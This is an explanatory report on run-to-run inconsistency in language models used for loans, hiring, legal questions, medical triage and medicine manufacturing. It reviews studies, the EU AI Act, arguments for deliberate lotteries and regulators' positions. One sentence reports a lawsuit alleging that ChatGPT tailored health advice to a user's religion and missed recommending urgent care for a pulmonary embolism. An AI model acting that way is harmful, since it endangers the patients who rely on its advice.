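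Complaints written in the style of older, better-educated or higher-status people did slightly better, but the share receiving money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. Individual decisions varied much more. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint in 3.8 percent of pairs, and GPT-5-mini did so in 6.3 percent. The group averages did not show this variation because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. Some rewrites changed a fact, but excluding those flagged by independent AI auditors made GPT-4o-mini's decisions only slightly more consistent.

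Most of this variation came from wording. When Priest repeated identical texts, GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero gave the same result on 97.2 percent of them. When Priest had every complaint rewritten in one plain style before the decision, GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social status fell by 94 and 87 percent, but its decisions did not become measurably more stable. A lender could therefore remove most of a bias and still make decisions about individual applicants that depend partly on chance.

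Research on hiring has found similar instability. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, repeatedly submitted identical fictitious résumés to eight public AI platforms, each time in a new conversation, and asked for a score from 1 to 100. Some models' scores hardly varied. The slower version of Gemini varied most, with a typical spread of 29.5 percent of its average score on an underqualified candidate's résumé. In a separate test, Webster changed only the candidates' names and found that bias depended on the model, the job and the combination of race and gender.

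Reliability statistics need careful interpretation here too. Grok 3 gave almost the same score each time it saw an identical résumé without a name, but it did poorly on Webster's formal measure of reliability. That measure compares the variation between repeats with the variation between candidates, so a system that gives nearly everyone the same score can do badly on it. Several models that looked unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) likewise found that many models did not consistently choose the better-qualified candidate. It also found that models did not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates.

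### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a system that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score counts as high-risk unless its purpose is to detect fraud. The EU has postponed the requirements for such systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Most of the technical requirements fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. A bank that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a credit-scoring tool can become the provider itself.

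Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, in enough detail to trace how it has worked. Firms that use the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and banks must keep them with the records that financial law already requires. These rules help people reconstruct a past decision, but they don't require firms to be able to replay it, and for credit scoring they don't require the log to contain the full prompt and answer.

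Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This wording, like "consistent intended performance" in the American rules on electronic records, concerns the level of performance and does not require identical outputs. Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and "inconsistencies". A regulator could apply that to a model that gives different answers to the same file, but the Act sets no limit on how often the answers may differ.

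The accuracy requirement limits variation indirectly. If each file has one correct decision, a disagreement rate of 10 percent implies an average error rate of at least 5 percent. This limit is weakest for borderline applicants, because the correct decision is often unknown or debatable.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm that made the decision must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

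EU data protection law already gives people some rights of this kind when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer in Austria who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. The court suggested that a firm could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a model's answers vary, an honest explanation of that kind would have to give probabilities. The bank might tell the car loan applicant that five years in the job would have raised the chance of approval from 50 to 90 percent, but it would also have to admit that the same application could have succeeded.

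## A proposal to randomise decisions on purpose

An applicant who complains that the same car loan application could have succeeded on another run is appealing to the old principle that decision-makers should treat like cases alike. Under this principle, outcomes may differ only when a relevant difference between the cases explains why. A lender may refuse one applicant and accept another because of their debts, but not because a different employee opened the file or a server was busier that afternoon.

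Whether two people count as alike under the principle depends on the purpose. A smoker and a non-smoker with the same finances are alike for a car loan but not for life insurance. A lender can satisfy the principle and still decide badly, for example by refusing everyone who has changed jobs in the past year. The principle also does not specify when the treatment has to be equal. If a hospital gives two equally needy patients each a 50 percent chance of receiving the only available kidney, it treats them alike before the draw but very differently after it.

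### Legal questions asked twenty times

Courts are strict about judges leaving decisions to chance. When Judge James Shull of Virginia decided a child custody case by tossing a coin, the state's supreme court permanently removed him from the bench. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) compares him with language models and reports that their answers to some hard legal questions also depend partly on chance.

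The study used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, so experienced judges had disagreed about every case. OpenAI's o1 reduced each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names to make the case harder to recognise. Three other models then each chose which party should win, 20 times per case, at temperature zero.

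| Model | Questions on which the 20 answers were not all the same | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The middle column counts unstable questions, not how often runs disagree. A question counts as unstable even if 19 runs favour one party and one favours the other, in which case only 10 percent of the pairs of runs disagree. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini were close to a 19-to-1 split. A legal expert who compared opposing answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the arguments, so a lawyer who asked once would have received a competent opinion and no hint that the next run might favour the other side.

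These models are about two years old, and newer ones do much better when the law gives a clear answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Kansas law capped the injured passenger's damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law would have given her $750,000. GPT-5 considered eight versions of the case 25 times each, with ordinary sampling on, and chose the legally correct state all 200 times, compared with 52 percent of the time for the judges. But each version was designed to have one correct answer, unlike the 500 cases on which judges had split.

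Variation persists on more open tasks. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) reports 1,000 runs per task on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Claude 4 models. Consistency was 97 to 100 percent on multiple-choice questions but only 17 to 61 percent on complex legal analysis. That measure required the reasoning to match as well as the conclusion, so the conclusions alone probably changed less often. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash's repeated answers to questions about contracts disagreed in 7 to 10 percent of comparisons.

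None of these tests repeats the original 500 questions on current models. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, reused five of those questions but measured whether a better advocate changes the verdict. Four models wrote arguments for randomly assigned sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and more than 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The verdicts therefore depended partly on the advocate's skill, which is as irrelevant to the merits of a case as a random draw.

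### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the applicant

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that a single employer or lender usually wrongs nobody by deciding arbitrarily, although most people would probably say that a lender who tosses a coin wrongs the loser. They work through several meanings of "arbitrary" and conclude that the most plausible complaint is that the firm has chosen a method that serves its own aims badly. For example, a lender wants borrowers who repay, and a poor model turns some of them away. But they see no reason why the lender owes it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently.

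They make two exceptions. Refusing someone because of race is wrong even when it serves the firm's interests, so arbitrariness isn't what makes it wrong. A firm that announces its criteria may also owe it to applicants to use them, since people spend time applying in the belief that it will. A lender that publishes its criteria and then decides an application on a rounding difference has arguably let the applicant down.

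Creel and Hellman's answer to the like-cases principle is weaker for language models. They say the principle requires a firm to apply its rule consistently and requires the rule to group people sensibly. They treat the second requirement as the complaint about inefficiency restated. They expect algorithms to meet the first almost automatically because the same inputs give the same result, but a language model can give different results for the same inputs. They accept that a rule may include a random element, as long as the firm puts everyone through the same procedure. But a lender that believed its model was deterministic never adopted a random element as part of its rule.

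### The same refusal everywhere

Creel and Hellman are much more worried about many decision-makers using the same arbitrary rule. An applicant rejected by one eccentric employer can apply to another. But if every employer uses the same screening program, and the program has learned from a few unrepresentative examples that graduates of a certain college make bad employees, those graduates will be rejected everywhere. Exclusion from most jobs or loans is a serious harm that needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks.

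If five lenders each refuse 30 percent of applicants and decide independently, about 0.2 percent of applicants (0.3⁵) will receive five refusals. If all five use the same deterministic model with the same prompt, 30 percent will. The total number of refusals is the same in both cases. A deterministic model repeats its mistakes on the same person at every lender that uses it, and again the following year if the file has not changed.

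*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides the first large-scale evidence of this effect from deployed hiring systems. It studied assessments from the vendor pymetrics, which sometimes used one model to screen applicants for several companies, so a rejection by one company automatically meant rejection by another. To keep the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 percent, an applicant would have to submit 25 applications, compared with 10 if the companies decided independently. An older study sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a pattern of rejections that closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

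Spreading decisions across different language models may not solve the problem. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which every model rejected some of the same job applicants. In the legal test, too, any two models agreed on 70 to 79 percent of answers, though each matched the courts only about half the time.

Other researchers are less worried. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and presents the information wasted by relying on one algorithm as a more convincing concern. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. The second result does not answer Creel and Hellman, because overall welfare can stay the same while the losses fall on fewer people.

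The proposal is to keep several models of similar accuracy and pick one at random for each decision. Suppose ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One model might select all ten except Alice, and another all ten except Juan. A firm that always used the first model would never interview Alice. Picking a model at random gives both applicants a chance without reducing accuracy.

### The argument for a lottery

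Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that fairness sometimes requires random allocation. They focus on goods for which there are more deserving people than supply, such as jobs, welfare benefits and organs for transplant.

The proposal's first premise comes from the philosopher John Broome. A person has a claim to something when fairness is the reason to give it to them, whether because of need, merit or desert. If two patients have equal claims to a kidney, a hospital that simply gives it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery at least gives the loser a real chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". He adds that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should deserve some chance too. A fair procedure therefore gives everyone with a claim some chance, with better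 odds for stronger claims.

A weighted lottery meets both conditions. If person i has a claim of strength cᵢ, the chance of being next to receive the good is

wᵢ = cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ

where the sum runs over everyone still waiting. With one place and three applicants whose claims are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the chances are 45, 40 and 15 percent. An ordinary ranking would give the place to the first applicant every time.

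The second premise is that a model can only estimate the strength of a claim. In a census dataset used to predict income, 95 percent of people have recorded characteristics that occur among both high and low earners, so no model could reliably sort them by income. Always choosing a score of 0.51 over one of 0.49 assumes more precision than such data can support.

The third is that the effects of decisions accumulate. Institutions that rank applicants similarly reject the same people, and an early rejection can weaken the next application, as when someone who missed a training place later competes with those who got one. Jain and colleagues conclude that institutions should allocate many scarce goods partly at random.

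The philosopher Brad Hooker had already argued against Broome that it would be very unfair if a weighted draw gave a medicine to a patient who would only lose a finger without it, rather than to one who would die. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. With 1,000 applicants for 250 places, the 125 with the strongest claims get places outright, the next 250 enter a weighted draw for the other 125 places, and the rest get nothing. This avoids Hooker's result but gives up part of Broome's principle, because the person ranked 375th has a chance and the person ranked 376th has none.

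Institutions can randomise some decisions with little loss of accuracy. Using Swiss data from 2003, Jain and colleagues had models select the quarter of unemployed people most likely to stay out of work for at least a year, as candidates for extra help. On average, 63.3 percent of those selected did stay out of work that long. Allocating half the places by partial lottery lowered the figure by 0.8 percentage points. In another version, they used Cooper and colleagues' retraining method and held a draw only among people on whom 11 copies of a model disagreed. For one type of model, this allocated 32 percent of the places by draw and lowered the figure by 0.2 points. In a simulation with more than two institutions, a partial lottery that lowered the figure by 2 points for each of them reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20 percent.

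### Merit, accountability and public trust

The applicant ranked 120th out of 1,000 loses nothing under this partial lottery, but the one ranked 130th can object that it ignores merit. Jain and colleagues reply that even someone who cares only about good results can count giving qualified people a chance as a good result. Their better reply is that the lottery may not sacrifice merit at all, because the ranking was already partly luck where a model cannot distinguish the 130th applicant from the 230th.

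That reply weakens as the uncertainty shrinks, so an employer with an accurate test has less reason to choose by lottery. The argument also does not fit loans well, although Creel and Hellman include them. A lender can often lend to everyone who qualifies, and a loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower.

Randomness could also weaken accountability. A dishonest official could refuse an enemy and blame the draw, and a loser who asks for a reason learns nothing about their own application. Creel and Hellman answer that a firm can have a good reason for holding a lottery, which the loser can understand without sharing it. When a firm picks at random among several models, each successful candidate has also impressed one of them. (An American lender would still have to work out how to describe a lost draw in an adverse action notice.)

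Making the draw public guards against a dishonest official. *Separate Random Number Generation from Correlated Sources* (2014) describes a procedure in which the authority first publishes a hash of the entry file and announces which future public data will supply the randomness. After the draw, it releases the files and the software so that anyone can check the entries against the hash and repeat the calculation.

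Public trust in randomised decisions is harder to win. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), survey participants were comfortable with using a more complex model when equally good models disagreed about a person, but strongly disliked choosing at random. The paper suggests that people may expect machine learning to find the best answer, and that explaining its limits might change their minds.

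Jain and colleagues mention that lotteries have been used for important decisions, such as allocating places at schools and medical schools and COVID-19 treatments. A simple design may help people accept them. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a more refined lottery for research grants, but says it may be harder to interpret than the Swiss National Science Foundation's method, which has a single threshold for randomisation.

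Jain and colleagues do not propose lotteries for every decision. In a criminal trial, defendants do not compete for a limited supply of acquittals, and each is entitled to a decision on the facts of their own case. Their argument therefore would not justify Judge Shull's coin toss or a bank drawing lots to decide which transactions are suspicious.

### Why variation between runs is not a lottery

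Nobody chose the odds in an inconsistent lending model, so it differs from a deliberate lottery even if, as a lender might argue, it gives a chance to some applicants who would otherwise face certain refusal. The odds depend partly on the temperature, so an engineer who changed that setting for an unrelated reason would also change the applicants' chances.

The odds do not reliably follow the strength of people's claims either. If models gave inconsistent answers only in close cases, different models should be inconsistent on the same cases. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, only 24 of the 500 questions produced inconsistent answers from all three models, and about 12 would be expected by chance. Most of the inconsistency was specific to one model, so it is a poor guide to which applicants are truly borderline.

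When a model refuses an application that had a 30 percent chance of approval, the log records the refusal but not the chance. An auditor could estimate that chance by running the application through the model many times, but only while the same model and settings remained available.

Accidental variation also favours people who try again. If an applicant has a 30 percent chance of approval on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one approval in three tries is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. An equally qualified applicant who tries only once has a 30 percent chance. The advantage goes to people who know the answers vary, have time to reapply or can pay a broker to do it. An employee who wants to help a friend can rerun the friend's application until the model approves it, and if the system saves only the last answer, the record won't show the earlier refusals.

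Inconsistent human decisions are not a fair lottery either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared judges' pretrial release decisions. Most judges decided similar cases the same way 60 to 80 percent of the time, and different judges agreed only about half the time, though some of these cases may have differed in ways the data did not capture. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a planned lottery because social bias concentrates bad outcomes on marginalised groups. The same objection applies to a language model whose unreliable decisions fall mainly on one group.

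Accidental variation softens systemic exclusion a little. An applicant with a 30 percent chance of approval at each of five lenders using the same model has an 83 percent chance of at least one loan, whereas a deterministic version that refused the applicant once would refuse them at all five. But variation doesn't help applicants whom the model wrongly refuses on every run, and they have the strongest complaint about a shared model.

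### What a defensible lottery would need

Suppose a bank has enough money for 100 hardship grants and receives 400 applications. Before applications open, it should publish its criteria and the rules for a random draw. It should then assess every file the same way, using fixed rules or the combined result of many model runs, so that one unlucky run cannot exclude anyone. Perhaps 60 applicants clearly qualify, 200 clearly do not, and the bank does not have enough evidence to rank the other 140. The 60 receive grants, and the 140 enter a draw for the remaining 40, each with about a 29 percent chance.

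The bank should run the draw outside the language model, with an ordinary random number generator. It can then set the odds exactly and save the entry list, the software and the seed, so an auditor can replay the draw even after the provider has retired the model. Each person gets one entry, even if they resubmit the form. The bank should tell the losers that they lost a draw and what evidence would have put them among the 60.

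If other banks run similar schemes, each needs its own draw. Banks that shared the software, the seed and the list of applicants would reject the same people every time, as they would if they shared a deterministic model. A lottery also cannot help applicants the bank has wrongly placed among the 200, who still need a way to appeal to a person who can correct the assessment.

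## Health questions asked again and through different products

Giving one person the right medical advice takes nothing away from the next, so there is no reason to distribute it by lottery. Yet a model's advice can vary from run to run. It can also vary between products, because a company may offer the same model through a public chatbot, a dedicated health service and an interface for other companies' software.

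### One model, three routes

*Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared how each of two OpenAI models answered health questions through different products. The researchers sent 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical consultation site, three times each by each route, always in a new conversation. GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, answered through ordinary ChatGPT, its health service (called Health), and the programming interface, or API, which most researchers use for tests. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then available to paying subscribers, answered through ChatGPT and the API with web search on. Health did not activate for eight questions about someone else's health, so its results cover the other 42.

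The researchers sent the API requests without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. ChatGPT adds its own instructions, and OpenAI does not document all of them. So the model receives different input through ChatGPT than through the API, even when the patient types the same question.

| Average across answers | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.3, Health | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
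|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| Asks the user for more information | 54% | 76% | 91% | 77% | 52% |
| Contains "I can't" or "I cannot" about its own role | 10% | 6% | 1% | 42% | 25% |
| Conditions, tests, treatments and referrals added to those in the question | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.7 |

The largest differences were in how the models responded. GPT-5.3 asked for more information much more often in ChatGPT than through the API, while GPT-5.4 did the opposite, so an auditor cannot apply a standard correction to API results. Follow-up questions matter medically because the patient's answer may show that a case is urgent.

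Pu and colleagues measured the overlap in clinical content between two answers by dividing the number of items they shared by the number of distinct items across the two. If one answer suggests a chest X-ray and a blood test, and another suggests a chest X-ray and an inhaler, the overlap is one third. For GPT-5.3, the clinical items added by two answers from the same route overlapped by 65 percent on average, compared with 62 percent for an answer from ChatGPT and one from the API. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 62 and 59 percent. Most of the variation therefore also occurred between repeated answers from a single route.

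The levels of care named in the answers, from self-care to calling 911, showed a similar pattern. For GPT-5.3, the overlap was 70 percent within a route and 66 percent between ChatGPT and the API. For GPT-5.4, it was 74 percent within a route and 71 percent between the two. These differences are small and could easily be due to chance.

These figures don't show how often the advice itself changed. Answers named about three or four levels of care each, presumably because many recommend one level and mention others in case the symptoms get worse. "Rest at home, but go to the emergency department if you struggle to breathe" names two levels. The same answer without the warning would overlap with it by only 50 percent, although the immediate advice is the same. Two answers could also name the same levels but recommend different ones.

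### What an audit through the API can miss

A hospital that tested GPT-5.3 through the API would underestimate how often ChatGPT asks patients for missing details, and one that tested GPT-5.4 would overestimate it. The results for levels of care are more reassuring, but 50 questions are too few to rule out a rare and dangerous difference.

The experiment also left out the consumer product's saved memories, medical records, earlier conversations and personal settings, any of which could change an answer. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health answers to a user's religious identity and did not recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Outside researchers cannot recreate that situation through the standard API. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers to provide a way to test the consumer versions at scale.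 Until then, researchers who want to see what patients see have to use the chatbots' own websites.

### The same question, days apart

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put each of 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots in early July 2026 and again about ten days later. Respiratory physicians, who did not know which chatbot had written which answer, compared each pair of answers side by side. They ignored differences in wording unless these would change what a patient was likely to do.

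| Out of 150 questions | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two answers would lead to different action | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| The two answers contradicted each other | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Major change in urgency | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Acceptable answers, first round | 132 | 122 | 111 |
| Acceptable answers, second round | 130 | 120 | 108 |

A major change in urgency meant a shift of at least two levels on a five-level scale, or a switch between emergency care and home or routine care. These cases can also appear in the first two rows. Such a change could lead a patient with a pulmonary embolism to go to hospital after one answer and stay at home after the other.

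The totals in the last two rows barely changed. Grok gave only three fewer acceptable answers in the second round, but the published agreement statistic implies that roughly 24 of its answers switched between acceptable and unacceptable, in both directions. Some of those switches may come from differences in grading, since two physicians sometimes rated the same answer differently. In the side-by-side comparison, which is better evidence, 23 pairs of Grok answers gave different or contradictory advice.

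Xiao and colleagues could not tell whether sampling or an unannounced update had caused the differences, because the websites show only a model's name. Their rates also don't describe everyday use, because the study deliberately overrepresented emergencies, which made up a third of the questions.

*Large language models for late-life depression* reports similar comparisons for 30 pairs of answers per chatbot. Major changes in urgency occurred in one pair for ChatGPT, two for Gemini and four for the Chinese chatbot Doubao. With so few pairs, Doubao's true rate could be from about 5 to 30 percent.

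### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Suppose two systems each decide whether 100 patients need urgent care, and each is right 80 percent of the time on average. System A is right about the same 80 patients on every run and wrong about the other 20. System B has an 80 percent chance of being right about each patient on each run. Two runs of A never disagree, while two runs of B disagree on an average of 32 patients.

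The two systems also endanger patients differently. A tester can identify the 20 cases system A gets wrong and look for a cause. System B can get any of the 100 cases wrong, including those it handled correctly in testing.

Real systems make both kinds of error. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested GPT-5.2 on telephone triage, which means deciding how urgently a caller needs care. They gave the model 50 invented notes, like those a nurse writes during a call, and asked it ten times to assign each note one of five levels of urgency. They tried the model alone, with web search, with a nursing guideline to read, and in a system that makes it apply the guideline question by question.

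| Method | Average accuracy | Right on all ten runs | Same wrong level on all ten runs | Level changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66% | 28 cases | 12 cases | 10 cases |
| Model with web search | 71% | 28 cases | 9 cases | 13 cases |
| Model reads the guideline | 92% | 43 cases | 1 case | 6 cases |
| Model applies the guideline step by step | 97% | 47 cases | 0 cases | 3 cases |

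Web search made the model more accurate on average but less consistent. A hospital that compared only accuracy would miss that three more cases received different levels of urgency on different runs. Without search, ten cases varied in this way, and about 27 percent of the runs in those cases differed from the most common level.

In the step-by-step system, the model selects one of 314 guidelines and answers its yes-or-no questions about the patient. Ordinary software then finds the most urgent question answered "yes" and returns the level of care assigned to it. The result is impressive, but nurses had edited and checked the cases to fit these guidelines. On two outside sets of cases, the system was right only 41 and 58 percent of the time, and clinical experts judged that these cases lacked details needed to apply the guidelines.

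Changing how a patient's case is presented can also change the advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared original and altered descriptions of the same cases, keeping only those for which most physicians gave the same recommendation both times. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B fell by 12.5 points on whether the patient should see a clinician and by 19.5 points on whether a test or referral was needed. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 16.3 and 15.6 points. Physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but selecting cases this way favored them. The models' losses are still worrying, though both models are small by current standards and stronger ones may do better.

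### How often clinicians disagree

Human triage is also inconsistent. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)*, two ophthalmologists who judged the urgency of the same patients reached a kappa of only 0.22. The study used narrow categories of urgency, which makes disagreement more likely.

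In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, raters triaged the same 30 written cases using a scale designed for use before patients reach hospital. All the raters agreed on only three cases, and nine cases received all four possible levels. However, a single rater's unusual judgment is enough to add a level to a case's results.

Two studies compared models with nurses on the same patients or cases. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses assigned the same triage level as physicians for 53 percent of about 1,500 children, compared with 76 percent for ChatGPT 4o and 47 percent for Grok 3, both older models. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, GPT-5.2 and two experienced emergency nurses triaged the same 50 cases. Agreement with the reference levels, measured by a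 version of kappa that penalises large errors more, was 0.90 for the model and 0.83 and 0.84 for the nurses.

These figures compare clinicians with one another or with a reference answer, whereas repeated runs compare a model with itself. Setting the two side by side is still fair from a caller's point of view, because a triage line connects them to whichever nurse is free. If two nurses would give different advice, the caller's treatment also depends on luck.

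The 50 telephone cases allow a rough comparison of consistency between nurses and a model. Five expert nurses chose the correct level of care 94.4 percent of the time, so on average two of them disagreed on at most about 11 percent of cases. Janiszewski and colleagues published an agreement statistic for GPT-5.2 alone, which implies that two of its runs disagreed less than 9 percent of the time. The model may therefore have been about as consistent as the nurses, although it was right only 66 percent of the time. The nurses' task was harder in one respect, because they chose among finer categories than the model's five levels. Nurses would probably disagree more about real callers, since the editors revised or discarded cases on which they disagreed.

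Even the "correct" urgency level can be disputed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined a test of consumer health AI. A clinician who judged 15 items chose a level within the test's accepted range on only six. The earlier test had found that AI gave too low an urgency in 51.6 percent of emergencies, but that result was based on four cases in 16 variants each. When clinicians disagree about a case, a model that changes its answer may be moving between two defensible opinions. A change is much harder to excuse where clinicians agree, so a useful study would report the two groups of cases separately.

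### What medical-device regulators have said

Regulators in the US and the UK acknowledge that generative models give variable answers, but neither has set a limit on how much a device's advice may vary. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised the issue with its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024. The agency's briefing paper, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), notes that generative products may provide "variable outputs for the same inputs", whereas people generally consider other AI models reproducible. The FDA labelled the paper as material for discussion, not guidance.

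According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee recommended that the evidence for a new device include its "repeatability and reproducibility". In measurement science, repeatability is how closely results agree when nothing changes, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions change, such as the operator or the laboratory. Running one triage note through the same product ten times would test repeatability, and running it through two products would test something close to reproducibility. The committee also advised that users may need to know that outputs might not be reproducible. It acknowledged that a manufacturer may struggle to supply the recommended evidence if its device relies on another company's model. The committee only advises the FDA, so its recommendations don't bind manufacturers.

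In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper and invited comments until October 19. The agency states on its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The law firm Covington suggests in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years.

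The paper lists variable outputs among the features that set generative devices apart, according to another law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA would relate a device's risk to how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It is also considering whether devices for patients are riskier than those for clinicians, because patients may be less able to recognise bad advice. For tools that decide how urgently someone needs care, it treats both overestimating and underestimating urgency as possible dangers.

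The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the device is monitored more closely afterwards, including by periodically repeating the original tests. This would protect patients from inconsistent advice only if the monitoring compared answers case by case, because the share of acceptable answers barely changed between Xiao and colleagues' two rounds.

The *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report*, from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), calls language models "non-deterministic". It comes from the AI Airlock, a programme in which the agency studies real products with their developers. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) adds that many regulatory concepts assume that devices are "static and functionally deterministic". The agency's web page for the Phase 2 report states that it is not formal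 guidance.

The MHRA is concerned largely with differences between testing and real use. In one Airlock project, the developers of Tortus, which writes notes from medical consultations, tested a safeguard against attempts to manipulate the system. It worked well in simulated tests but made no significant difference in real use, because users were not attempting manipulation. The MHRA also argues that regulators should judge AI errors against current clinical practice. Clinicians in the programme acknowledged that they could not guarantee more than 99 percent accuracy in their own transcription.

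These efforts may not cover the chatbots many patients use. Covington notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative products count as medical devices, and the MHRA has no authority over products that are not medical devices. A person who asks a general chatbot about chest pain may be relying on a product whose consistency no device regulator has checked.

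## The European draft rule that medicine makers use only deterministic models

In July 2025, European inspectors proposed a rule for medicine factories that is much stricter than those American or British regulators have set for medical devices. The draft, Annex 22, covers only AI models that return identical outputs for identical inputs, and it would keep generative AI out of critical work.

### What good manufacturing practice covers

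Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules that medicine makers follow so that every batch has the right identity, strength and purity. The rules also cover ingredients, equipment, staff, procedures and records, because testing the finished product is not enough. If 100 vials in a batch of 100,000 are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, it has only a 2 percent chance of finding a contaminated one. A manufacturer must validate its process, which means collecting evidence that the process reliably makes an acceptable product. Any later change goes through change control, a documented assessment of whether that evidence still holds.

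The EU publishes its good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines as Volume 4 of EudraLex, with annexes on special subjects. Inspectors working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA) were revising the annex on computer systems when they decided to write a separate one on AI, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). They wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include inspectorates outside the EU.

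Annex 22 would be guidance, since the binding duties come from EU legislation. It would still have a wide reach, because factories exporting to the EU have to meet EU standards wherever they are (Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*).

The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, treats an application as critical if it has a "direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity". A model that checks photos of filled vials and rejects the cracked ones is clearly critical, while one that drafts a training slideshow is not. The category is broad because it includes data integrity, meaning complete and accurate records. For example, software that copies a temperature from a handwritten log into a batch record could corrupt the record, even though it never touches the medicine.

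The draft rule doesn't settle what counts as a "direct" impact when a person reviews a model's output. For example, if a language model writes the first version of a report on a failed batch and a manager edits and signs it, the manufacturer could claim that only the manager's decision has a direct impact.

### What the draft requires of a model

In critical applications, a model has to be static, meaning that its weights no longer change, and deterministic. The draft rules out models that "might not provide identical outputs" for identical inputs, and then rules out generative AI and large language models by name. Manufacturers may use them in non-critical work, where qualified and trained staff must take responsibility for making sure that the outputs suit their purpose. (The American bank guidance also leaves out generative AI, but because the technology is new and changing quickly.)

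The remaining requirements suit a model that sorts things into categories, such as the one that inspects vials. Before testing the model, the manufacturer has to describe its intended use, including rare kinds of input, and set acceptance criteria, such as the share of defective vials it must catch and the share of good vials it must let through. The model has to do at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau notes that most organisations lack the figure needed for this comparison, because they have never measured the error rate of the people now doing the work.

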